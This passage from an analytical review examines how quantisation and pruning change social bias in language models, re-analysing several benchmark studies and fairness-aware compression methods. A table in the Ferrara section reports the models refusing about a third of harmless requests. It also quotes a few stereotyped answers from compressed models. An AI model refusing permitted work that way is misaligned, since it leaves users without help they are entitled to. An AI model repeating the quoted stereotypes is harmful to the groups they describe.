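### Flips away from stereotypes

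Rath and Maliakkal state that far more questions moved towards stereotypes than away from them, but they don't say how many moved away. They report only that stereotypical answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits among questions that had been "always stereotypical". That description can't be quite right, because the starting figure would then be 100%. The numbers fit the 6,233 cases in which the original model gave at least one stereotypical answer, counting each question once per model.

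On that reading, it is possible to estimate the flips in both directions, measured in whole questions:

gained = 10,393 × 0.195 + 8,642 × 0.155 + 11,176 × 0.055 ≈ 3,980

lost = 6,233 × (0.958 − 0.706) ≈ 1,570

The decimals in the first line are the average shares of stereotypical answers at 3 bits on questions each model previously answered without bias. The two totals differ by 6.6% of all 36,444 cases, close to the reported rise in stereotypical answers from 17.5% to 24.2%.

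The models gained about five stereotypical answers for every two they lost. About 26% of the stereotypical answers disappeared, while only about 13% of the answers to previously unbiased questions became stereotypical, but the total still rose because there were almost five times as many unbiased questions at the start. This is what one would expect if heavy compression simply disrupted answers of every kind.

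The same figures change the meaning of another result. Rath and Maliakkal found a much larger effect when they looked only at questions on which the original model already gave stereotypical answers, and took this as evidence that compression amplifies existing tendencies. They measured the effect with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The average h was 0.74, compared with 0.18 for all questions. But a fall in stereotypical answers from 95.8% to 70.6% gives an h of 0.73, so the large effect appears to be a reduction in these answers, not an increase.

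Anti-stereotypical answers matter too. Rath and Maliakkal report the average shares of stereotypical and "unknown" answers, and the remainder must be anti-stereotypical:

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Stereotypical | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical | 11.4 points | 11.5 points |

The average BBQ bias score, in the last row, did not change. Stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers replaced the lost "unknown" answers in almost equal numbers. Rath and Maliakkal argue that a heavily quantised model loses its ability to withhold judgement and falls back on stereotypes from its training data. The figures fit the first claim well, but if the models were also falling back on stereotypes, most of the lost "unknown" answers should have become stereotypical. Users would still see more stereotypical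 answers than before, which may be harmful even with an unchanged bias score. The average also covers three models, so it could hide one that became more one-sided.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that 8-bit quantisation changed few answers and that stronger quantisation changed more. They also agree that averages can hide these changes. Their BBQ results are compatible, since Hua and colleagues found little change in the BBQ score and Rath and Maliakkal's averages imply none. They disagree mainly over interpretation, with Rath and Maliakkal emphasising the rise in stereotypical answers and Hua and colleagues emphasising flips in both directions.

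The two teams also measured different behaviour. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the full text of each option, and the models almost never favoured "unknown". Rath and Maliakkal had the models choose a letter, and the original models chose "unknown" about three quarters of the time. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the scoring method probably explains much of the difference. The first method mainly shows which group a model favours when it has to choose, and the second also shows how often it declines to choose. Rath and Maliakkal saw most of their effect at 3 bits, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

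Quantisation can also make models more willing to answer "unknown". *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested 50 other quantised models on ambiguous BBQ questions, where "unknown" is correct, and disambiguated ones, where the text contains the answer. Twenty-six gave fewer biased answers than their originals, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often on disambiguated questions. In the most extreme case, an 8-bit version of the small model SmolLM2, biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and unjustified "unknown" answers rose by 16.0. Its accuracy hardly changed, because it gained correct "unknown" answers on ambiguous questions and lost a similar number of correct answers on disambiguated ones.

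Paxton and colleagues also asked each model the same questions using five differently worded prompts. The share of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 quantised models. About three models would have done so if the direction under each prompt were an independent coin toss, which suggests that some of the effects are stable. For the other 36, a researcher could have reported either a rise or a fall in bias, depending on the prompt.

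## Stereotypes in open-ended answers, from four bits to one

Most of the bias tests described so far give a model fixed sentences or answers to choose from, but people usually ask chat models open questions. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found that compressed models that do well on multiple-choice and refusal tests can still produce stereotypes when they write freely. An independent judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers from compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a chat model with 27 billion weights. The paper presents increased bias as a side effect of compression, but Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the original 16-bit model, so we don't know how common the stereotypes were before compression.

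### Effective bits per weight

Ferrara used compressed versions that companies had published as downloadable files. The label on such a file can be misleading, because the file often stores some parts of the network more precisely than the label suggests. In the Qwen version labelled 2-bit, the feed-forward layers use 2.14 bits per weight, but the attention layers use 3.55 and the output layer 4.53. Ferrara therefore measured each file:

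effective bits per weight = total bits used to store the weights ÷ number of weights

| Label | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 |
| 4-bit | 5.235 | 4.901 |
| 2-bit | 2.789 | 2.220 |
| Ternary | 2.128 | – |
| 1-bit | 1.128 | – |

The 4-bit and 2-bit files use 11% to 40% more bits than their labels imply. Two files with the same label can therefore have different levels of compression.

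The ternary and 1-bit versions come from the company PrismML. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* explains that every weight in the 1-bit version is −1 or +1, and that the ternary version also allows 0. Each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, which adds 0.125 bits per weight and brings the 1-bit version to 1.125. A ternary weight needs only log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so it could take up 1.71 bits with its share of the scale factor. Current software stores it in 2 bits, for a total of 2.125.

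These versions also differ from the others in how they were made. PrismML (2026) says in its press release that it trained them on Google's processors, whereas the 4-bit and 2-bit files were made by post-training quantisation. A difference between the 2-bit and 1-bit versions may therefore come from PrismML's training as well as from the lower precision.

### Open requests and control tests

The open-ended requests come from MBTP, a benchmark that Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2026) introduced in *A Multilingual Social Bias Benchmark Incorporating Thinking Processes*. Ferrara selected 320 of them, covering 13 social categories in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each request comes with a stereotypical claim and a copy with the groups swapped. The model receives only the request, and the judge uses the claims to identify which stereotype to look for.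 The Qwen versions answered each request six times, with some randomness in word choice.

In one request, a user planning business workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. The first judge rated all six answers from the 4-bit version neutral. One answer from the 1-bit version described the pace of work as "slower and more social than German or Dutch standards".

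In other prompts, the user asks for a stereotype outright. A French user wants a joke based on a cliché about Chinese people, and a Russian user wants a line for a character in a novel who agrees with a prejudice about Jews. The 4-bit version refused both requests and the 1-bit version complied. Complying may still be harmful, but it differs from offering a stereotype unprompted.

The control tests measured refusals, multiple-choice bias and general ability. The table gives the results for Qwen in per cent, without reasoning before the open-ended answers:

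| Measure | 16 bits | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected MMLU | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, Qwen judge | Not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
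| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, independent judge | Not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |

Qwen3.6-27B kept choosing "unknown" on BBQ even at 1 bit, whereas the three smaller models Rath and Maliakkal tested gave fewer "unknown" answers at 3 bits. Ferrara warns that BBQ questions may have been in Qwen3.6-27B's training data, in which case it could have learned to recognise the format.

### Good test scores and stereotyped answers

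There is good evidence that a model can do well on a multiple-choice bias test and still give stereotyped open-ended answers. Gemma-4-31B answered about 99% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, but the independent judge found stereotypes in 27.6% of the 4-bit version's open-ended answers and 31.7% of the 2-bit version's. In a screen of five smaller models from different families, the same judge found stereotypes in 20% to 30% of answers.

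*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) did not study compression, but its results support the same conclusion. It had 23 leading models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages and looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. Every model produced associations that human raters considered harmful, such as one between low income and little education. The models also produced associations that they rated as harmful when asked. A model, compressed or not, can evidently recognise a stereotype in a test and still use it in a story.

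The one-in-four figure is less certain than the gap itself because it depends on what counts as a stereotype. One user asked in Spanish for a paragraph praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador. The 1-bit version praised those colleagues for their dedication, creativity and team spirit. A judge that rated the severity of stereotypes counted this as genuine endorsement of a stereotype, although the model had done little more than follow the request.

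### The choice of judge

Ferrara first used Qwen3-8B as the judge because it was fast. It belongs to the same family as the main model under test, so Ferrara had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 rescore the answers as an independent judge. The two sets of scores differed in both the level of bias and the trend. In Qwen's scores, stereotypes were uncommon but almost doubled between the 4-bit and 1-bit versions. In Claude's scores, they were common throughout and rose by about three percentage points between the 4-bit and 2-bit versions, then stayed level.

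In a separate check on 160 answers, Claude Sonnet-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-pro agreed 85% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The Qwen judge's ratings did not correlate with either independent judge's. It had matched about 94% of the labels on MBTP's own reference answers, so its success on prepared examples did not carry over to what the models wrote. Agreement between two language models also doesn't prove that their ratings are correct. Le Jeune and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.64, between models' and people's ratings of how harmful an association was.

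Even taken at face value, the Qwen judge's results are weak evidence of a steady rise. Ferrara's counts by language add up to 81 stereotyped answers for the 4-bit version, 101 for the 2-bit version and 147 for the 1-bit version, out of about 1,920 each. If the answers were independent, the first increase would be about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, and the second about 3. But the six answers to each request are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The second increase is clearer, but it is also the one that compares files from different makers.

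The 1-bit version produced more stereotyped answers than the 4-bit version in all eight languages, according to the same judge. The increase ranged from two answers in Spanish and German to 19 in Russian.

Ferrara illustrates the change with 48 requests for which all six answers from the 4-bit version were neutral and at least one from the 1-bit version was not. Requests selected this way can only show changes towards stereotypes, and the paper does not count the requests that changed the other way. Some answers would also have changed by chance, because the models chose their words partly at random. The severity judge rated the 48 cases from 0 to 4. Ten scored 0, meaning no biased content, and none scored 4.

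### Other tests for a rise

The best evidence that compression increased bias comes from CEB, a second benchmark, which measures how often a model produces a biased continuation. Each Qwen version wrote about 960 of them:

| Judge | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| Independent | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |

Both judges found a substantial rise between the 4-bit and 2-bit versions, and the independent judge's 9.5-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions also come from the same maker. But the comparison covers only one model, and Ferrara does not explain why the judges differed almost fourfold on the 4-bit version but nearly agreed on the 2-bit one.

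General damage to the model could also have contributed. Ferrara argues against this because scores on MMLU-Redux and a test of school mathematics hardly fell in the 2-bit version. However, PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the page for its ternary file, reports that a 2-bit version of the same type scored 57.5% on a difficult mathematics competition, while the original scored 93.3%. PrismML has a commercial interest in showing that rival files perform badly, but the result suggests that easier tests can miss a serious loss of ability.

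The five-family screen found no general rise. It compared 8-bit and 2-bit versions, and the table gives the Qwen judge's results:

| Model | 8-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.9% | 5.8% |

Three rates rose and two fell, with an average increase of about 0.3 percentage points. None of the changes was distinguishable from chance under either judge. The independent judge scored only 60 answers per version. With that few answers, a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the screen could have missed a sizeable change.

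### The missing 16-bit result

Ferrara did not generate open-ended answers from the original Qwen model, so neither judge had any to score. The results therefore show that the compressed versions produce stereotypes, but not that compression caused them. If the original produced stereotypes in 35% of its answers, for example, compression would have reduced the bias. The 8-bit versions in the screen are the nearest substitute for an uncompressed baseline, but they came from other models.

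The paper's wording is inconsistent with this limitation. The abstract calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantisation, then says it is less certain whether bias increases further with compression. The conclusion says open-ended answers grow "markedly more biased", but two sentences later leaves open whether bias rises. In the limitations section, Ferrara says that independent judges need to rescore the full set of answers before anyone relies on a particular level, and that detecting a trend within each model family would take several hundred to more than a thousand requests per version.

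In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (August 2026), Ferrara describes the trend more carefully, writing that greater compression does not reliably make a model more biased and that the answer depends on the judge. But the article ends with a warning that a model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased", a comparison that requires the missing 16-bit result. Ferrara also writes that any change must come from compression alone, overlooking the training behind the 1-bit version.

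The article also wrongly says that the labels understate how much a model has been compressed, by a factor of three to 14. In the paper, the labels overstate the compression by 11% to 40%, and three to 14 is roughly how many times smaller the compressed files are than the 16-bit original. These errors do not affect the article's main recommendation, that developers should test the version they release and include open-ended questions in several languages.

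### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B can write out their reasoning before they answer. Ferrara tested both with this feature off and on, again using the Qwen judge:

| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4-bit | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen, 2-bit | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen, 1-bit | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemma, 2-bit | 6.9% | 6.4% |

Reasoning roughly halved the rate in Qwen but barely changed it in Gemma, even though Gemma wrote 2,000 to 3,000 characters of reasoning. The comparison covers only one model from each of two families, though the abstract describes the result as a difference between "some families" and others. Ferrara reports no independent scores for answers written with reasoning on, so the apparent benefit also depends on the Qwen judge, whose ratings did not match those of the other two judges.

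Ferrara suggests that reasoning helps only if the model reconsiders the stereotype. Reasoning can also make bias worse. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) identifies two ways this happens. The model either uses a stereotype as its main justification or brings in irrelevant information. Ferrara did not check whether either occurred in Gemma.

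### Calibration data and fragile behaviour

To explain why refusals might survive compression when open-ended answers do not, Ferrara treats rounding as random noise. Let m be the model's lead for a continuation without the stereotype over one with it, and σ the typical size of the noise. If Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ)

Removing one bit roughly doubles the noise, σ. If the lead is twice the noise, doubling the noise raises the probability of a flip from 2.3% to 16%. If the lead is ten times the noise, the probability stays below one in a million even after doubling. Ferrara proposes that safety training gives models a large lead when they refuse harmful requests but only a small one when they avoid stereotypes in ordinary answers. Hua and colleagues similarly found that uncertain answers flip most often, but Ferrara did not measure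 the leads. The independent judge's results also fit the proposal poorly, because the rate of stereotypes did not change between the 2-bit and 1-bit versions, even though the noise should have roughly tripled.

Another part of the explanation is that some quantisation methods give more bits to the weights that most affect performance on a calibration sample. In Ferrara's model, the method allows each weight a rounding error with variance θ/H, where H is the weight's importance on that sample and θ is a constant set by the total number of bits. A weight with an importance of 0.1 therefore gets 100 times the variance of one with an importance of 10. If the model relies on the less important weight to avoid a stereotype, the method does little to protect that behaviour.

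The argument holds only if the calibration sample makes little use of the weights that help a model avoid stereotypes. Ferrara did not measure this, and instead cites the paper's own finding that general ability survived compression while open-ended answers became more biased. That reasoning is circular, and it relies on the increase in bias that the paper elsewhere calls provisional.

Unsloth, which made the 4-bit and 2-bit files, says its calibration data is a hand-curated set of 300,000 to 1.5 million word-pieces. It chose the data to preserve general quality, not fairness, but processing ordinary text can still involve the weights that matter for stereotypes. The explanation also cannot account for the 1-bit version, which had the largest increase in stereotypes according to the Qwen judge. That version uses the same precision throughout the language network, so no group of weights gets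 extra bits.

To test this directly, researchers could quantise the same model twice to the same size, once with ordinary calibration data and once with data that includes requests like those in MBTP, and compare both versions with the 16-bit original. They could also protect selected weights, as one method tested in several languages does.

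## Compression methods given a fairness objective

Ordinary compression is designed to keep a model's outputs close to the original's, regardless of which groups the remaining errors affect. Some researchers have added a fairness objective, such as equal accuracy for two groups or similar treatment of sentences about men and women. Their experiments test whether compression can reduce bias when it is designed to do so.

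Some of these methods are designed to keep disparities at the original model's level, while others are designed to reduce them. Suppose the original model is 90% accurate for group A and 80% for group B, and ordinary pruning lowers these figures to 88% and 74%. A method that spreads the loss evenly might give 85% and 75%. Its 10-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap left by ordinary pruning, but the same as the original's. To show that a method reduced bias, researchers have to compare the resulting model with the original, not only with one compressed by an ordinary method.

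### Removing weights that mainly help one group

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, pruned classifiers that diagnose skin diseases. (The method for image generators described earlier has the same name but is unrelated.) They estimate how much a group's loss would rise if a weight were deleted:

importance = ½ × curvature of the group's loss × weight²

This is the Hessian term from the Taylor expansion used by Tran and colleagues, applied to one weight at a time. Each weight then gets a score:

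score = importance to the worse-served group − β × importance to the better-served group

FairPrune deletes the weights with the lowest scores. With β at 0.33, a weight with an importance of 0.02 to the worse-served group and 0.10 to the better-served group scores −0.013. A weight with an importance of 0.02 to both groups scores 0.013. FairPrune deletes the first weight before the second, even though this does more damage overall, because its objective explicitly includes raising the better-served group's error.

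The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of diagnoses that are correct with the share of cases found. Pruning removed 35% of the classifiers' weights in the skin-tone test and 50% in the gender test. Ordinary pruning here uses the same importance formula but does not distinguish between groups.

| Patients | Original | Ordinary pruning | FairPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.507 |
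| Lighter skin | 0.473 | 0.475 | 0.459 |
| Gap | 0.073 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Women | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.707 |
| Men | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| Gap | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.003 |

FairPrune made both gaps smaller than in the original classifier, but scores fell for all four groups, and the gaps narrowed because the better-served groups lost more. The share of cases found fell from 73.3% to 67.4% for women and from 68.4% to 67.5% for men. A hospital that adopted the pruned classifier would miss more disease in women without finding more in men.

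The later paper *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) presents a method that removes whole channels instead of single weights. It reports a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the method is added to several existing classifiers.

### Equal losses of accuracy

Hashemizadeh and colleagues set a different goal for the constrained pruning method mentioned earlier. They limit each group's excess loss of accuracy:

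(fall in the group's accuracy) − (fall in overall accuracy) ≤ tolerance

If the tolerance is two points and overall accuracy falls by three, no group's accuracy may fall by more than five. The paper states that equal accuracy across groups is not its aim, so a network that starts with a 10-point gap can meet the limit and keep that gap.

The method's weakness on new photographs also appeared in a UTKFace test that grouped people by both race and gender, with 92.5% of the network's weights removed. On training photographs, the worst-affected group lost 30.7 points more than the network as a whole after ordinary retraining, but only 2.3 points more after retraining with the constraint. On new photographs, the gap was 3.6 points after ordinary retraining and 3.3 with the constraint, a difference well within the variation between runs.

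Results were similar on FairFace with 99% of the weights removed. On new photographs, the largest excess was 2.1 points with ordinary retraining and 2.0 with the constraint. Hashemizadeh and colleagues also quote a largest excess of 10.7 points for FairGRAPE, which, like FairPrune, selects weights by their importance to each group. A method designed for fairness can evidently do worse than ordinary pruning followed by careful retraining.

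### How Fair-GPTQ changes the rounding

In *Fair-GPTQ*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin bring a fairness objective to language models. Fair-GPTQ extends GPTQ's squared error by using pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. It minimises

‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + α‖Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖²

X₀ holds the layer's inputs for the stereotypical sentences, and X₁ holds those for their counterparts. The first two terms are GPTQ's usual error. The third measures the difference between the compressed layer's outputs for the two sentences, and α sets its weight. This term is zero only when the outputs are identical, so the objective favors reducing the difference below its size before compression.

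The solution has two steps. The first shifts the weights before any rounding:

W ← W − WBH⁻¹

where B = 2α(X₀ − X₁)(X₀ − X₁)ᵀ and H = 2(X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ) + B. GPTQ then rounds the shifted weights in its usual way, using H to calculate its adjustments.

A layer with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the first weight, 0.80, multiplies an input shared by both sentences, and the second, 0.37, multiplies an input that is +1 for "he" and −1 for "she". If the shared input is 1, the outputs are 0.80 + 0.37 and 0.80 − 0.37. The grid points are 0.2 apart and α is 0.5:

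| Version | Weights | Output for "he" | Output for "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80, 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPTQ | 0.80, 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fair-GPTQ before rounding | 0.80, 0.185 | 0.985 | 0.615 | 0.37 |
| Fair-GPTQ after rounding | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ordinary rounding slightly increases the difference. Fair-GPTQ's shift halves it, and rounding then adds a little back.

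The paper illustrates the method with pairs like this one, which differ only in the group they name. But its calibration data comes from StereoSet, whose pairs typically name the same group but describe it differently, as in a "timid" or "rowdy" librarian. Making a layer respond alike to two opposite descriptions could weaken distinctions the model needs, which may explain some of the loss in language ability.

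### What Fair-GPTQ gained and lost

In the main experiments, the researchers quantised two base models, Mistral-7B and OPT-6.7B, to 4 bits. They applied the fairness term to two weight matrices per layer, either in all layers or only in the lowest tenth. The GPTQ rows below use the same StereoSet sentences without the fairness term. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a passage, and guessing would score 25%.

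| Model and version | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 65.95 | 64.01 | 5.50 | 60.9% |
| Mistral, GPTQ | 65.77 | 63.79 | 5.74 | 59.6% |
| Mistral, Fair-GPTQ, all layers | 63.92 | 62.60 | 6.76 | 55.4% |
| Mistral, Fair-GPTQ, lowest layers | 63.09 | 62.66 | 7.33 | 47.1% |
| OPT, original | 67.98 | 66.97 | 10.24 | 50.5% |
| OPT, GPTQ | 67.74 | 66.88 | 10.83 | 49.8% |
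| OPT, Fair-GPTQ, all layers | 67.26 | 66.92 | 13.21 | 46.4% |
| OPT, Fair-GPTQ, lowest layers | 63.51 | 64.35 | 13.26 | 47.0% |

All the Fair-GPTQ versions scored closer to 50 than the originals, but the largest improvement, 4.5 points, still left OPT at 63.5. Mistral with the lowest layers changed kept only 77% of its HellaSwag score, contrary to the abstract's claim that the method preserves at least 90% of the original accuracy.

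As with Pythia, the results can be checked against a smaller original model, OPT-1.3B, which has a CrowS-Pairs score of 65.47 and a perplexity of 13.97. OPT-6.7B with its lowest layers changed did better on both measures, so loss of ability alone probably does not explain its lower stereotype score. With the fairness term in all layers, OPT-6.7B had a higher stereotype score than OPT-1.3B.

The researchers also quantised three chat models and tested them on UnQover, a set of ambiguous questions about two people or groups. The correct answer is always "unknown", and the table shows how often the models chose it:

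| Model | Original | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 14.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 25.6% | 39.8% |

These are the clearest improvements over the original models. However, UnQover lacks BBQ's disambiguated questions, so it cannot detect whether a model answers "unknown" too often. CrowS-Pairs scores improved only for LLaMA, from 62.7 to 59.5, and worsened slightly for the other two models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Fair-GPTQ reduced OPT's nationality bias from 5.32 to 0.52, but the 5.32 is for OPT compressed with GPTQ, not the original model.

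### Fair-GPTQ and other debiasing methods

*Fair-GPTQ* also compares the quantised OPT-6.7B with 16-bit versions treated by INLP, Self-Debias and SentenceDebias. The table covers race only, and the last column applies Nadeem and colleagues' ICAT formula to the reported scores:

| Version | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Language-modelling score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.43 | 68.80 | 93.63 | 58.4 |
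| INLP | 68.99 | 68.90 | 93.76 | 58.3 |
| Self-Debias | 55.81 | 57.64 | 60.99 | 51.7 |
| SentenceDebias | 69.38 | 68.78 | 93.75 | 58.5 |
| Fair-GPTQ, lowest layers | 56.69 | 65.27 | 90.64 | 63.0 |

Fair-GPTQ has the best ICAT score. Its StereoSet score would have fallen only to about 67.5 if random answers had caused the drop in its language-modelling score, but it fell further. However, Fair-GPTQ had an advantage on this test because its calibration sentences came from another part of StereoSet.

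The CrowS-Pairs scores are probably not comparable. The scores for the original model and Fair-GPTQ match whole numbers of answers out of 508 pairs, while the other three match whole numbers out of 516. The scores may therefore come from two versions of the test, which could explain why INLP and SentenceDebias appear to make the model much more biased while leaving its other scores almost unchanged.

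Fair-GPTQ has a more certain advantage in speed. It took less than 15 minutes, compared with more than one hour for INLP and five for SentenceDebias, and it produced a smaller model.

### Debias-SparseGPT and the original model's disparities

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, adapted the paired-sentence approach to pruning. They started from SparseGPT, which deletes weights and adjusts the others to offset the damage. Their method minimises

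½(‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖²) + ‖(W − Ŵ)(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The last term looks similar to Fair-GPTQ's but is meant to preserve the original disparity. It penalises any change in the layer's difference between the two sentences, including a reduction.

In the two-weight layer, for example, if one weight has to go, SparseGPT compares penalties of 0.80² = 0.64 and 0.37² = 0.14, and deletes 0.37. The outputs for "he" and "she" are then both 0.80. The new term multiplies the penalty for deleting the second weight by five, to 0.68, so Debias-SparseGPT deletes 0.80 instead. The outputs become 0.37 and −0.37, so in this artificial case the fairness term preserves the original difference of 0.74, which ordinary pruning would have removed.

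The main experiment removed one of every four neighbouring weights from nine models. The table gives the percentage of questions to which each model correctly answered "unknown":

| Model | UnQover, original | UnQover, SparseGPT | UnQover, Debias-SparseGPT | BBQ, original | BBQ, SparseGPT | BBQ, Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 70.7 |
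| Vicuna-1.5 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 21.5 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 74.4 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Aya Expanse | 33.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 35.6 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 39.9 | 43.4 | 48.5 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek | 27.9 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 33.2 |

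Debias-SparseGPT beat SparseGPT on UnQover in all nine models. The paper reports the same for BBQ, but its figures show an improvement in five models and a decline in the other four.

After Debias-SparseGPT, five models had higher UnQover scores than before pruning. Ordinary SparseGPT had already raised the score in four of those, so the fairness term cannot account for the whole increase. LLaMA also dominates the average. Without it, the average UnQover score was 46.0% before pruning, 42.7% after SparseGPT and 45.2% after Debias-SparseGPT, so the fairness term recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the originals. On BBQ, only Qwen2.5 scored higher than before pruning, by 0.3 points.

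Proskurina and colleagues suggest that LLaMA changed so much because the original model's answers were uncertain. Even when it was right, its average entropy was 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, compared with 0.11 for Qwen2.5. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that uncertain answers flip most often. But LLaMA's BBQ score fell, so the method did not make "unknown" answers more likely on every test.

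The fairness term had little effect on general ability. LLaMA scored 59.8% on MMLU, against 59.1% with SparseGPT and 63.2% originally.

With heavier pruning, the calibration data mattered far more than the fairness term. When the researchers removed two of every four neighbouring weights from Qwen2.5, its UnQover score fell from 73.2% to 28.5% with SparseGPT and 24.9% with Debias-SparseGPT. Adding 256 ordinary conversations without stereotype pairs to the calibration data improved these scores to 42.5% and 47.3%. Synthetic calibration images also limited the damage in face recognition without an explicit fairness objective.

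### Critical weight protection in several languages

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, keep selected weights at 16 bits and quantise the others. To select them, they measure how sensitive the model's preference between a stereotype and its opposite is to each weight:

fairness score = average squared gradient of the preference gap − β × average squared gradient of the ordinary loss

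The preference gap is the absolute difference between the model's losses on the two options in a StereoSet item. The ordinary loss is the model's loss on Wikipedia text. A similar score identifies weights that matter for responses to harmful requests, and the method ranks weights by the sum of the two scores. Keeping a weight unchanged preserves the model's current behaviour, whether biased or not, so the method is not designed to reduce bias directly.

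The researchers kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and used 4-bit AWQ for the rest. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit model uses. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would lower the average to 6.4 bits. The toxicity score in the table measures how well a model detects toxic comments, and comments about particular groups count for most of the score. A score of 0.5 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

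| Test and model | Original | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English CrowS-Pairs, Gemma | 60.9 | 62.6 | 61.6 |
| English CrowS-Pairs, LLaMA-3.1 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| English CrowS-Pairs, Qwen2.5 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 60.3 |
| French CrowS-Pairs, Gemma | 52.1 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| French CrowS-Pairs, LLaMA-3.1 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| French CrowS-Pairs, Qwen2.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
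| Toxicity score, Gemma | 0.490 | 0.417 | 0.481 |
| Toxicity score, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Toxicity score, Qwen2.5 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.758 |

Protection restored most of what Gemma lost on the toxicity test, although the original Gemma did no better than guessing. LLaMA and Qwen did slightly better than their originals. Most of the other differences are small, and in two of the six CrowS-Pairs comparisons, ordinary AWQ scored closer to 50 than the protected version.

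Before testing protection, Al Hakim and colleagues compared five quantisation methods across languages. On MBBQ, a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, bias scores changed least in English, but the changes were tiny. The largest was 0.013, in Turkish, on a scale from −1 to 1, excluding one combination that produced unusable answers. On CrowS-Pairs, English scores varied more than French ones. The researchers report that protection generally maintained fairness in the non-English MBBQ languages, though in a few cases the results were slightly worse than those of ordinary AWQ or the original model.

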